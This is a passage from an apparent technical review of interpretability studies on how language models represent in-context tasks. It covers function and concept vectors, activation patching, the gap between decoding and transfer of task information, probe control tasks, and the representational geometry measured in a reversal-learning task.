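To find out whether concept vectors can change a model's answers, the researchers wrote prompts that demonstrate two tasks. A typical prompt gives three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then a query. Without intervention, the models tended to translate the query. The researchers added a vector to the residual stream at the last token and measured how much the probability of the antonym rose, using 100 prompts for each relation.

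For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the first piece of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". These are the two tokens whose probability rose most after the researchers added each vector, in percentage points:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
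| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts thus carried the language as well as the right relation. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model output an opening bracket. The concept vectors had much the same effect whichever prompt format they came from.

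Other relations and models showed a similar but less consistent pattern. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched but often lost them when the formats differed, especially when the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts also raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did. They seem to carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language rather than anything specific to French.

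A Spanish variant gives better evidence that concept vectors encode the relation independently of language. The prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo". If the vectors had encoded "English antonym", they should have favoured an English word. However, both kinds of vector had smaller effects in this variant.

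The strength of the intervention complicates the comparison. For each model, the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength that worked best on average across formats. They report multiplying the vectors by 10 or 15. In their earlier paper, Opiełka and colleagues found that a factor of 10 worked best for concept vectors but a factor of 1 for function vectors. Multiplying a function vector by 10 also multiplies its format component, which may be why the model opened a bracket. In the patching experiment, a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts, at its ordinary strength, helped the model answer open-ended questions.

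But strength cannot explain everything. In the earlier paper, function vectors from multiple-choice prompts barely changed the model's answers even at their ordinary strength, and concept vectors from those prompts also failed. For those experiments, the researchers chose heads using three relations instead of seven, and used prompts that mixed ten demonstrations in random order. The later success of concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts may depend on such choices.

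The researchers also compared the model's full set of next-token probabilities after steering with vectors from different formats. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was lower for concept vectors. A vector with no effect would score zero, so some of this advantage could reflect the weaker effects of concept vectors, although the researchers present the measure as independent of effect size. The "salty" example is more convincing because the two kinds of vector had effects of similar size in that case.

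The researchers describe steering only with the vector for the relation in the prompt. A vector for a different relation would have been a useful control, because the prompt demonstrates only two tasks and anything that discourages translation could make an antonym more likely. If the concept vector for plurals also raised the probability of "sweet", the antonym vector's effect would be weak evidence that the vector represents antonyms.

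### Does the model use the invariant heads?

Concept vectors have little effect when the prompt contains no demonstrations. The earlier paper reports accuracies of 14% and 2% with concept vectors for the smaller and larger Llama models, compared with 50% and 58% with function vectors. That comparison was uneven because the concept vectors combined three heads and the function vectors 20 or 100. But concept vectors still had minimal effects in the later study, which used the same number of heads for both. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains.

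The poster's conclusion is therefore too simple. The concept vectors did change the model's answers in the steering experiment, and the outputs of function-vector heads contain something that works across formats. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the heads with the largest effects in patching are not the ones whose whole outputs vary least with format.

Other results from the earlier paper also show a loose link between invariance and performance. Concept vectors often grouped by the right relation even when Llama 3.1 70B gave a wrong answer. This is not surprising, since a model can recognise that it should give an antonym and still pick the wrong one. The results for "previous" and "next" are stronger evidence. The model correctly answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists and 62% of those about positions, although no head had a common representation of either relation.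 But the two kinds of question may have little in common, since naming the day after Monday requires stored knowledge of a list, while finding the letter after an asterisk only requires reading the prompt.

The researchers offer two explanations for the concept-vector heads. These heads may detect the relation, which the function-vector heads then apply. This would fit the account by Han and colleagues, in which a model first encodes a task and then decodes it into an answer. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads may be a backup circuit that works independently and contributes little while the main circuit is intact.

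Patching one head at a time can overlook a backup head, depending on the direction of patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose that two heads are redundant, so that either is enough to produce "Dirty". If a researcher restores one of them in a corrupted run, the right answer returns, and she detects that head. If she instead corrupts one of them in an intact run, the other still produces the answer, and she detects neither. The results reverse when the model needs both heads, because restoring one does nothing, while corrupting one is enough to lose the answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third case, in which the heads' contributions add up and patching in either direction can detect them.

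The AIE measures the effect of restoring heads in corrupted runs, so it should detect redundant heads but can miss heads that work only together. If the concept-vector heads could produce the answer alone, patching them should have raised its probability, and adding their outputs to a prompt without demonstrations should have worked too. Neither happened, which counts against the simplest backup account. A backup could still go undetected if it becomes active only when the main heads fail, because its average output from intact runs would then lack the necessary signal.

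One version of the detection account would fit all the results. Function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, and a concept vector might determine which demonstrations they attend to. In a prompt with antonyms and translations, an antonym vector would direct them to the antonyms. It would have no effect on a corrupted prompt, which has no antonym pairs, or on a prompt without demonstrations. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by adding a concept vector to a two-task prompt and measuring whether the function-vector heads attend more to the antonyms.

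The order of the heads provides another check, because a head can only influence heads in later layers, and similar averages per layer do not show which heads come first. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function-vector head that patching identified most consistently is in layer 31, and another is in layer 35. The earlier paper found that concept vectors worked best in this model when added at layer 31, roughly where the concept-vector heads emerge. Those heads could therefore influence the function-vector head in layer 35, but only those in layers before 31 could influence the one in layer 31.

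Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by disabling the concept-vector heads in ordinary few-shot runs. If the detection account is right, the outputs of the function-vector heads should distinguish the relations less clearly, and accuracy should fall. If the backup account is right, disabling the concept-vector heads alone should have little effect on either, but disabling both sets of heads should reduce accuracy more than disabling the function-vector heads alone.

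They would have to disable the heads as a group, because removing a single redundant component may change nothing, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows mathematically. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes suitable controls for patching several heads together. It compares the chosen heads with an equal number of random heads, and patches in activations from prompts that share the rule but none of the tokens.

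The choice of function-vector heads also matters for these tests, because different measures of effect can select different heads. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) chose heads for instruction-based function vectors by using gradients to estimate each head's contribution. Their vectors led to higher accuracy than vectors built from heads chosen by patching. If such a method also selected concept-vector heads, the small overlap between the two rankings would be partly due to patching one head at a time.

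## Where in the prompt the task can be read, and where it can be transferred

Most of the experiments so far used the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. But a model could work out the task well before that, since a few demonstrations are often enough to identify it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for information about the task throughout the prompt. After the first complete demonstration, a classifier could identify the task from almost any token they tried, but transferring the task to another prompt mostly worked only from the colon before an answer.

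### Two tests at each token

The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models. A demonstration in their prompts has two lines, such as "Q: true" followed by "A: false". The 14 main tasks all have short answers. Some appeared in earlier studies, such as antonyms, capitals and translation into French. Others involve short lists, for example picking the first of five words or counting the colours in "snake, gold, indigo".

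Every demonstration, whatever the task, contains the same five tokens: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A", and the colon before the answer. Any difference between tasks in these tokens' activations must therefore come from the text before them.

The researchers trained a separate linear decoder for each of these tokens at each layer to identify which of the 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. They used 100 activations per task and held out a quarter of them for testing. Random guessing would be right 7% of the time. They also tested transfer by overwriting the residual stream in a prompt without demonstrations, as Hendel's group had done. Each activation replaced the one at the matching token, so an activation from "Q" replaced the one at "Q". They searched for the best layer separately for each kind of token.

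Decoding was almost perfect at all five tokens. Transfer worked well from the answer colon but was close to zero from the other four in most tasks. The exceptions included picking the first of five words and picking out the colour in lists such as "blue, dolphin, swan". The researchers suspect that transfer partly succeeded in these cases because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the input, so a model that repeated the input would often look right.

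A transferable activation appears at one answer colon, is mostly absent from the format tokens that follow, and reappears at the next colon. The researchers found the same pattern with function vectors in Qwen3, but they could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3.

A model that kept one running estimate of the task and passed it from token to token would not produce this pattern. The pattern is still compatible with the Bayesian account, which does not specify whether the model recomputes its estimate each time.

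### Where the answer colon gets the task

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemma 2 needs task information from the format tokens in the middle of the prompt. They used five tasks, including capitals and past tenses. To cut the path from one position to another, they replaced what the second position's attention heads could read at the first with values from a prompt of random words in the same format. Cutting all paths through every separator except the one before the final answer made the model's answers only slightly worse.

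The paths from the demonstrated answers to that last separator mattered much more. The model mostly failed when these paths carried activations computed from random words, but it still succeeded when they carried activations from other valid demonstrations of the same task. Task information therefore seems to reach the last separator directly from the demonstrated answers, which would explain why the model does not need a transferable activation at the format tokens in between.

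Bakalova and colleagues also found that task information builds up before the last separator. When each demonstration could draw only on its own input and answer, accuracy at naming capital cities and capitalising words fell below 60% of the full model's. Adding paths between the inputs of different demonstrations, or between their answers, brought the circuits to at least 90% of the full model's accuracy with ten demonstrations. Li's group tested only format tokens, so they could have missed transferable information at the demonstrated words. The two studies also used different generations of Gemma and prompt formats.

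### More demonstrations

In 12 of the 14 tasks, activations from the answer colon transferred better when the prompt had more demonstrations. Few-shot accuracy rose too, and the ratio between transfer performance and few-shot accuracy stayed fairly stable. One activation can therefore combine evidence from many demonstrations.

The exceptions in Gemma 3 were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. More demonstrations improved the model's own answers, but even with 32, transfer recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in all three model sizes. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that a single activation may not be able to restart.

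Two other results fit this explanation poorly. In Gemma 3, the task of giving the colour's position in a list of three words transferred, even though it also requires the model to check the words. In Qwen3, translation into French and picking the first of five words also transferred badly, although neither involves a running count.

Another possibility is that overwriting the hidden state at the answer colon erases what the earlier layers had computed about the query. Function vectors avoid this because researchers add them to the residual stream, but they also did poorly on the difficult tasks. Both methods change only one token at one layer. The task operator of Xiong and colleagues, which acts in every layer, worked much better than a task vector at reversing a sequence, so the limits of the method may explain single-patch failures more than the limits of the model do.

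### Answers with several parts

The researchers also used tasks whose answers have several parts. In one, the model has to give the antonyms of three words. In another, it has to give an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes".

In an ordinary few-shot run, the model can go back to the demonstrations before each part of the answer, but a patched run has no demonstrations, so the later parts depend on what the inserted activation contained. For some repeated tasks and list operations, one activation was enough for the whole answer. In others, accuracy fell after the first part. When the parts belonged to different tasks, the activation restored only the first task. The researchers measured this decline only on queries that the model had answered completely correctly with eight demonstrations, so the difficulty of the later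 parts does not by itself explain it.

They then looked for the later tasks at the commas in the answer. Activations taken from the matching commas in few-shot prompts restored the next part 20–46% of the time, depending on the model, but almost never the part after that. Activations from the answer colon, placed on the same commas, worked less than 1% of the time. The colon could still contain information about the later tasks, because an activation that mainly makes the model produce an antonym would not get "Athens" from "Greece" either way.

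### One signal or two

Li and colleagues distinguish an inert representation of the task's identity, which persists through the prompt, from an active one that appears when the model needs it. However, decoding and patching differ in sensitivity. The decoder is trained on labelled activations and only has to tell 14 tasks apart, while a patched activation has to make the model produce the exact answer.

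Suppose antonym and translation prompts differ by 2 units along some direction at the colon before the answer and by 0.2 units at the line break, while prompts for the same task vary by about 0.02 units. A decoder could separate the tasks perfectly at both tokens. But if later layers responded only to differences above 1 unit, transfer would work only from the colon. Researchers could test for such a threshold by amplifying the difference between tasks at the line break before patching.

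Transfer can also fail because of where the activation is placed. An activation placed on "Q" can affect the answer only if later layers carry information from "Q" to the last token, and they may not normally do so. The researchers therefore also placed activations from the other tokens onto the answer colon. Activations from the colon after "Q" then partly restored some tasks. In Qwen3, activations from the answer colon also worked to some extent when placed on other tokens. These effects varied between tasks and models, but they show that the main test missed some transferable information.

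To compare the two kinds of information, the researchers trained a decoder on the four tokens from which transfer mostly failed, then tested it on the answer colon in other prompts. They used one layer of the largest Gemma 3 model and about 30 tasks. The decoder was always right for tasks with a single output and right about 75% of the time for a group of list operations that included reversal. The tasks therefore differ along some of the same directions at the four tokens and at the answer colon.

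The researchers also found the 20 directions along which the transferable activations varied most. For the simpler tasks, 40–60% of what the decoder used lay within these directions, compared with 10–25% for list operations. They conclude that decodable and transferable information occupy partly overlapping subspaces. But the directions with the most variation are not necessarily the ones that make transfer work. A more direct test would transfer only the part of the activation that the decoder uses, and then only the rest.

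### What the decoder might be reading

A decoder could identify many of these tasks just by recognising words. The researchers therefore repeated the decoding with nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, and accuracy remained high.

These nine tasks still differ in the lengths of their lists and answers. Reversing five words gives five words, while picking the first of five gives one. The nine tasks have five different combinations of lengths, so a decoder that could read only the lengths would be right 56% of the time (5/9), compared with 11% for random guessing. A stricter control would use only the tasks that pick the first, middle or last of five words. Their prompts have the same lengths, so telling them apart requires information about how each answer relates to its list.

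Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, offer a more general check. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

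| Probe | ELMo layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Small neural network | Second | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

The small neural network was about as accurate as the linear probe on parts of speech but could memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy alone also suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech slightly better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may instead be easier to recognise in the first layer, and that the probes used this. The same problem can affect comparisons between tokens.

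Li's group did not report a control task. They could have assigned every word a random number from 1 to 14 and trained the same decoder to predict the number assigned to the last demonstrated answer. If this decoder succeeded on new prompts containing words from the training prompts, the original decoder could also have used those words to identify the task.

The control labels have to preserve the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences. Its control probes stay at baseline, while the real ones score between 0.94 and 1. This is good evidence against overfitting, but the control cannot detect a probe that relies on individual words, because shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels.

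*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning will work when patched. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To control for this, the study also trains probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes outperformed these controls in all 50 cases in the main analysis. Such probes could also help with Li's question, because they are trained to distinguish activations that transfer from those that don't.

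One objection to selectivity is that a high control score may come from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on parts of speech. This small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggest the opposite. Even when tags are assigned at random, the activations may already contain the information needed to predict them, since any activation that identifies the word also determines its tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, which does not require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity.

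### From decodable to used

Better controls can show what a decoder reads, but they don't show that the model uses it. Ritchie and colleagues examine the step from one to the other in neuroscience. They call it the decoder's dictum, the principle that if researchers can decode information from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They reconstruct the argument for it from four premises:

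1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the experimental conditions.
2. If the activity represents something, it must be possible to decode it, because the brain has to do so.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. A linear classifier is similar enough to the brain's own readout to stand in for it.

They accept the first three premises, at least for the sake of argument, and reject the fourth. A linear classifier can use any difference between conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. In one fMRI study they cite, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area V5/MT+. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do.

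Some of this mismatch may come from the coarseness of fMRI, a problem that language models avoid because their activations can be recorded exactly. The fourth premise is also more plausible for a language model, because its attention heads and MLPs first apply linear maps to the rescaled residual stream. With suitable weights, a later layer could therefore read almost anything that a linear probe can.

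But a trained model's weights are fixed, and they may not respond to the direction the probe uses. Li's results at the line break are a likely example, since the decoder was nearly perfect there and transfer mostly failed. So even when a linear probe can decode information from exact recordings, the model may not use it.

Ritchie and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that no working scientist believes the dictum, and they reply with examples from influential studies and reviews.

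The results for motion are also evidence against a narrower version of the dictum, restricted to the places where decoding works best. Poor decoding can be misleading too. Single-cell recordings in monkeys show that certain face-selective areas strongly represent a face's identity, but a classifier could not decode identity from fMRI of the same areas. The restriction would hardly help in Li's experiment, because decoding was almost perfect at all five format tokens.

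The last objection is that decoding is convincing when it predicts behaviour. In one experiment, researchers could decode an object's shape category from two visual areas, but only one area showed decoding that depended on whether the person answered correctly. Ritchie's group consider this useful but insufficient evidence, because the decoded information may only correlate with the information the brain uses. They prefer to test a psychological model of how people use the activity. For example, people should respond more slowly to stimuli whose activity lies closer to a classifier's boundary between two categories, and two studies found that they do.

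Patching is a more direct test, but a failed transfer shows only that an activation does not produce the right answer under that intervention. A language model learns to predict every token in a text, including the questions. At the colon after "Q" in a prompt about capitals, it has to predict another country, which requires some information about the task. Task information at this colon may therefore be useful before the model has a query to answer, so "inert" is too strong a description of the information that Li's decoders found outside the answer colon.

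Decoding on new prompts, with controls for vocabulary and length, can show that the model has computed something that differs between tasks by the time it reaches a given token, but not that this is the task as the researcher defines it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a similar point by decoding the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form in a simulation. The decoding worked because the two forms correspond systematically, although they represent numbers differently.

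### How much of a rule the model has recovered

The labels in a decoding experiment usually name whole tasks, but a model may have inferred only part of a task. For instance, a decoder might identify the counting prompts because their answers are number words, even if the model has not inferred what to count.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested how much of a rule models can recover from demonstrations by asking them to write the rule down. Each input has seven or eight attributes, such as "x1=high" and "x2=low", and the label is HELP or HURT. One rule might be that an item helps only if x1, x2 and x4 are all low or medium. Other rules require at least one condition to hold, or at least a certain number of them. The prompt states which of these three forms the rule has. The researchers wrote 48 rules and gave four models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, 100 or 200 demonstrations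 of each. They checked every possible rule and found that 200 demonstrations always left only one that fit, and 100 did so in all but one case, so a model's failure to find the rule was almost never due to ambiguous evidence.

The models were right 67–83% of the time when they predicted labels directly, but the rules they wrote gave the right label for only 50–63% of the same queries (random guessing would get 50%). On average, the models listed about seven attributes as relevant, nearly all of those available, and never listed exactly the right set.

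A model's direct predictions can be fairly accurate even if it hasn't recovered the whole rule. Suppose items have three attributes with three possible levels each, and the rule requires every attribute to have one of two permitted levels. If half of the queries are positive, a model that checks only one attribute will still be right 74% of the time. A decoder trained to identify the rule might also succeed, because the activations would reflect the attribute the model checks. Liu and colleagues likewise note that decoding task information does not reveal which parts of a concept a model has recovered, or whether it has included irrelevant ones.

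The score for attributes is somewhat too harsh for rules in which every condition must hold. If a model lists an irrelevant attribute but permits all three of its levels, the rule still works the same way, yet the model loses the point. The researchers avoided this problem by also comparing the outputs of the written and correct rules over the range of possible inputs. By that measure, the models recovered at most 6% of the rules from demonstrations alone.

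Telling the models which attributes mattered raised this to between 19% and 84% when every condition had to hold, but left it at zero for the other two forms. When the researchers also supplied the permitted levels, the prompt contained the complete rule, and recovery was above 80% for rules requiring all conditions or at least one. The researchers then added one wrong level for each relevant attribute. Recovery fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule form, although the demonstrations contradicted the added levels. The models evidently had trouble using the demonstrations to correct a rule they had been given.

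A model may use a rule that it cannot write down, since writing the rule and predicting a label are different readouts. A model can also write rules correctly but fail to predict labels. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only to write rules that require a certain number of conditions recovered 96% of new rules, but its direct predictions fell to chance. Training on both tasks raised recovery to 97% and the accuracy of direct predictions to 98%.

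## A test taken from recordings in the human hippocampus

In most of the experiments so far, the task stayed the same from the first demonstration to the query. Zeng and Wang's June 2026 preprint, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, uses a reversal-learning task that changes several times within the prompt without notice. They took the task and the analysis from *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), a study of single-neuron recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, in patients with epilepsy. Its first author describes the study at length in his thesis (Courellis, 2025, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*).

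Zeng and Wang's recordings show that a certain arrangement of activations tends to appear when a model infers the current rule, and their training experiments show that imposing this arrangement can help. They conclude that it is a mechanism by which models infer the rule, but neither result shows that a model trained in the ordinary way relies on it.

### Four words and two contexts

Each session uses four nonsense words. Every word has a correct response, left or right, which earns $25 or $5. There are two contexts, and the correct response to every word is reversed between them, as in this example:

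| Word | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| baf | left | right |
| teq | right | left |
| zir | left | right |
| dru | right | left |

A session has 10 to 16 blocks of 15 to 32 trials each, and the context switches after each block. The model reads all the earlier trials as lines of text, such as "baf left $25", followed by the current word. The researchers then check whether the model gives a higher probability to "left" or "right".

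Suppose "baf" is the first word after a switch to context 2. The model answers "left", which is now wrong. If the next word is "teq", a model that learns each word separately will answer "right", because it has not yet seen "teq" in the new block. A model that has learned that all the words reverse together can answer "left". Repeating the correct response to "baf" would not work, because that response is correct for only one of the other three words. If the model reliably answers correctly at this point, it must therefore have applied evidence about one word to another.

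Correct responses do not show that the model represents the context as such. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) gave monkeys a similar task in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* and noted that an animal could also succeed with a large look-up table of trial sequences. A language model's prompt contains something like this table. After reading "baf right", the model could find an earlier stretch of the prompt that contains the same line and copy the response that "teq" had there.

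Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They excluded sessions in which the model had not learned the responses by the end of the blocks. They counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the second new word after a switch was significantly above 50%. With 11 switches, for example, this requires at least nine correct answers.

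Larger models showed inference in more sessions (the rank correlation with size was 0.89), and people showed it more often than any group of models. But the comparison with people is uneven because the researchers excluded 17 of 58 participants for overall accuracy below 80%, while models only had to beat chance on the trials just before each switch. A person who relearned every word after a single error would make four errors in an average block of 23.5 trials and score about 83%, so the 80% cutoff would have excluded most people who needed more errors to relearn each word.

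The feedback also differed. People saw $0 after a mistake, while the models' prompts always gave the correct response and its reward, even if the model had predicted the other response. The models therefore learned about a switch from a correct demonstration, although the preprint's main text suggests they learned from a penalty. This makes their version of the task closer to ordinary few-shot prompting.

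### Two measures of abstraction

Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if a linear decoder trained to read it in some conditions can still read it correctly in others. They measure this with cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), the decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, averaged over the possible choices of which conditions to leave out. In ordinary decoding, the test trials come from the same conditions as the training trials.

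In this task, a condition is a combination of context, correct response and reward. Each of the eight conditions corresponds to one word in one context. To compute CCGP for context, both groups of researchers train the decoder on three of the four conditions in each context and test it on the remaining two, which gives 16 possible splits.

The second measure, the parallelism score, needs no decoder. The researcher pairs each condition in context 1 with one in context 2, subtracts one average activation from the other, and scales the difference to length 1. This gives four coding directions, v₁ to v₄. The score is their average cosine similarity, for whichever of the 24 possible pairings makes it highest:

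> PS = max over pairings of (1/6) Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, summed over i < j

*Neural population geometry* (2021), a review by Chung and Abbott, credits Bernardi's group with introducing this score.

An invented example with two words shows how these measures differ from ordinary decoding:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word a | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.2) |
| Word b | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.2) |

The first coordinate encodes the word, and the second encodes the correct response, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The third contains a faint signal for the context. A decoder trained on all four points can use the third coordinate alone, with a boundary at 0.1, to identify the context correctly every time.

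A decoder trained only on word a has two training points, which differ mainly in the second coordinate. If its boundary is halfway between them, it assigns a point (x, y, z) to context 2 whenever y + 0.2z is greater than 0.52. For word b, this sum is 1 in context 1 and 0.04 in context 2, so the decoder is wrong both times. It fails because it has learned to detect a response that goes with context 2 for word a but with context 1 for word b. A decoder trained on word b fails on word a for the same reason, so the CCGP is 0. The two coding directions, before scaling, are (0, 1, 0.2) and (0, −1, 0.2). Their cosine similarity is −0.96 / 1.04, or about −0.92. The other way of pairing the points gives the same value, so this is the parallelism score.

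If the context signal were ten times as strong, 2 instead of 0.2, a decoder trained on either word would always be right about the other. The CCGP would be 1, but the parallelism score would be only 0.6, because the response still changes in opposite directions for the two words. Both measures therefore depend on the strength of the context signal relative to everything else that changes between contexts. Manifold capacity, the measure Kirsanov's group used, does not test this kind of generalisation.

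Real neurons can show the same gap between decoding accuracy and CCGP. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons from two monkeys, in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. In one prefrontal area, a decoder could identify the context with about 90% accuracy after an image appeared, but CCGP was at chance.

### Sessions with and without inference

Zeng and Wang recorded the models' activations at two stages of each trial. The baseline stage is the last token before the current word, and the stimulus stage comes after the word, when the model is about to respond. For the main results, they joined the activations from all layers except the first and last into one vector and used only trials that the model answered correctly.

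They analysed context in two ways. One analysis uses the eight conditions described above. The other trains the decoder on two of the words and tests it on the other two. In each cell below, the first number is for sessions without inference and the second for sessions with it:

| Analysis and stage | Layers | Context decoding | Context CCGP | Context parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions, baseline | All | 0.895, 0.921 | 0.884, 0.911 | 0.598, 0.702 |
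| Eight conditions, stimulus | All | 0.728, 0.861 | 0.576, 0.666 | 0.468, 0.549 |
| Pairs of words, stimulus | All | 0.788, 0.862 | 0.754, 0.850 | 0.407, 0.495 |
| Pairs of words, stimulus | Higher third | 0.843, 0.922 | 0.814, 0.916 | 0.451, 0.534 |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant and fairly specific to context. At the stimulus stage, the correct response was easier to decode in sessions with inference, but its coding directions were less parallel. The word itself could be decoded almost perfectly in both groups.

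The eight-condition analysis also showed the largest differences in the higher layers at the stimulus stage, where decoding rose from 0.70 to 0.88, CCGP by 0.155 and parallelism by 0.064. Decoding in the middle layers was 0.71 in both groups. In the lower layers it rose from 0.35 to 0.45, but both values are worse than guessing, so the increase is not evidence of a usable context signal.

The two analyses give very different CCGP values at the stimulus stage partly because the eight-condition version penalises activations that encode the word. Suppose an activation encoded only the word, and the researcher held out "baf" in context 1 and "teq" in context 2. The training data would contain "baf" only in context 2 and "teq" only in context 1, so the decoder would get both held-out conditions wrong. This happens in 12 of the 16 splits, and in the other four, the two held-out conditions have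 the same word and the decoder performs at chance. The expected CCGP is therefore 0.125, well below the usual chance level of 0.5.

The analysis with pairs of words avoids this problem because each word appears either in both contexts of the training data or in neither, so it is the better evidence that the context signal generalises. A control experiment in the preprint also fits this explanation. Context CCGP and parallelism partly recovered when the researchers removed the directions that encoded the word, response and reward, but not when they removed the same number of random directions.

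At the baseline stage, CCGP adds little to ordinary decoding. Zeng and Wang could hardly decode the word at this stage, so they seem to have labelled the activations by the upcoming trial. The previous word, only a few tokens back, should have been easy to decode. The next word is random, so leaving out the trials that will continue with "baf" doesn't make the test harder. This would explain why CCGP and decoding are almost equal in the first row of the table. In the studies of monkeys and patients, the researchers labelled the baseline activity by the previous trial, which makes CCGP a real test of generalisation.

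### What the difference could mean

Even in sessions without inference, a decoder could identify the context with about 90% accuracy before the current word appeared. A general lack of information about the context is therefore unlikely to explain the models' failures in those sessions. Zeng and Wang suggest that inference depends on organising this information along a more consistent direction. That would fit the rise in baseline parallelism from 0.60 to 0.70.

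However, the context can be decodable even if the model has inferred nothing. In the example mapping, the line "baf right" occurs only in context 2. If an activation encodes only the last line of the prompt, a decoder trained on the same session can learn which lines belong to which context. The decoder might also recognise individual blocks, because each block contributes trials to both the training and the test data. Holding out whole blocks for testing would prevent this.

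The averages also provide little information about the moment when inference happens. A typical block has more than 20 trials, and only one is used to classify the session as showing inference or not. On most of the others, the model has already seen several words in the new context. Measuring the geometry only on the trials right after a switch would be more informative, because that is when a model that infers the context and one that relearns each word should differ most.

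Another problem is that the researchers sorted sessions by performance and then pooled them across models, so large models, which showed inference more often, contributed more of the sessions with inference. Suppose a small model always has a parallelism score of 0.42 and shows inference in 3 of 30 sessions, while a large model always scores 0.60 and shows it in 15 of 30. The average score would be 0.57 for sessions with inference and 0.48 for sessions without, although neither model's geometry changes when it shows inference. This hypothetical gap is about as large as the one measured at the stimulus stage.

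The significance test does not solve this, because it shuffles the session labels across all the models together. Shuffling them only within each model would solve it. The same pooling also affects the preprint's result that sessions with larger shifts in attention around a switch tended to have higher context CCGP and parallelism.

Comparing correct and incorrect trials is less affected by differences between models. Within the sessions that showed inference, context geometry was weaker on error trials, especially when measured by parallelism. But many errors come right after a switch, when the activation may still encode the old context although the researchers have labeled the trial with the new one. Courellis excluded the first trial of each block from his comparison of errors, and Bernardi and colleagues excluded the first five trials after a switch. Zeng and Wang do not describe a similar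 exclusion.

### Training on the task and training the geometry

Zeng and Wang trained the models in two ways to test whether the geometry matters. Both methods add a small set of trainable weights to the models and leave the original weights fixed.

In one experiment, the models were trained to predict the responses and rewards in new sessions of the same task, with different nonsense words from those in the final test. The share of sessions that showed inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the second new word after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.77. Context geometry also improved in the eight-condition analysis, where the average across all layers rose from 0.591 to 0.666 for CCGP and from 0.481 to 0.638 for parallelism.

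The models thus developed a more abstract representation of context without being trained directly on geometry. But they were trained to give the correct responses, including those that require inference, since the training objective excluded only the first trial after each switch. Training could have improved the models' answers in some other way and changed the geometry as a side effect.

The other experiment trained the geometry directly and did not train the models to predict text. For each combination of response and reward, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations in the two contexts. This gives four vectors, d₁ to d₄. The training objective penalises any angle between them, essentially by minimising

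> Σ [1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)], summed over i < j

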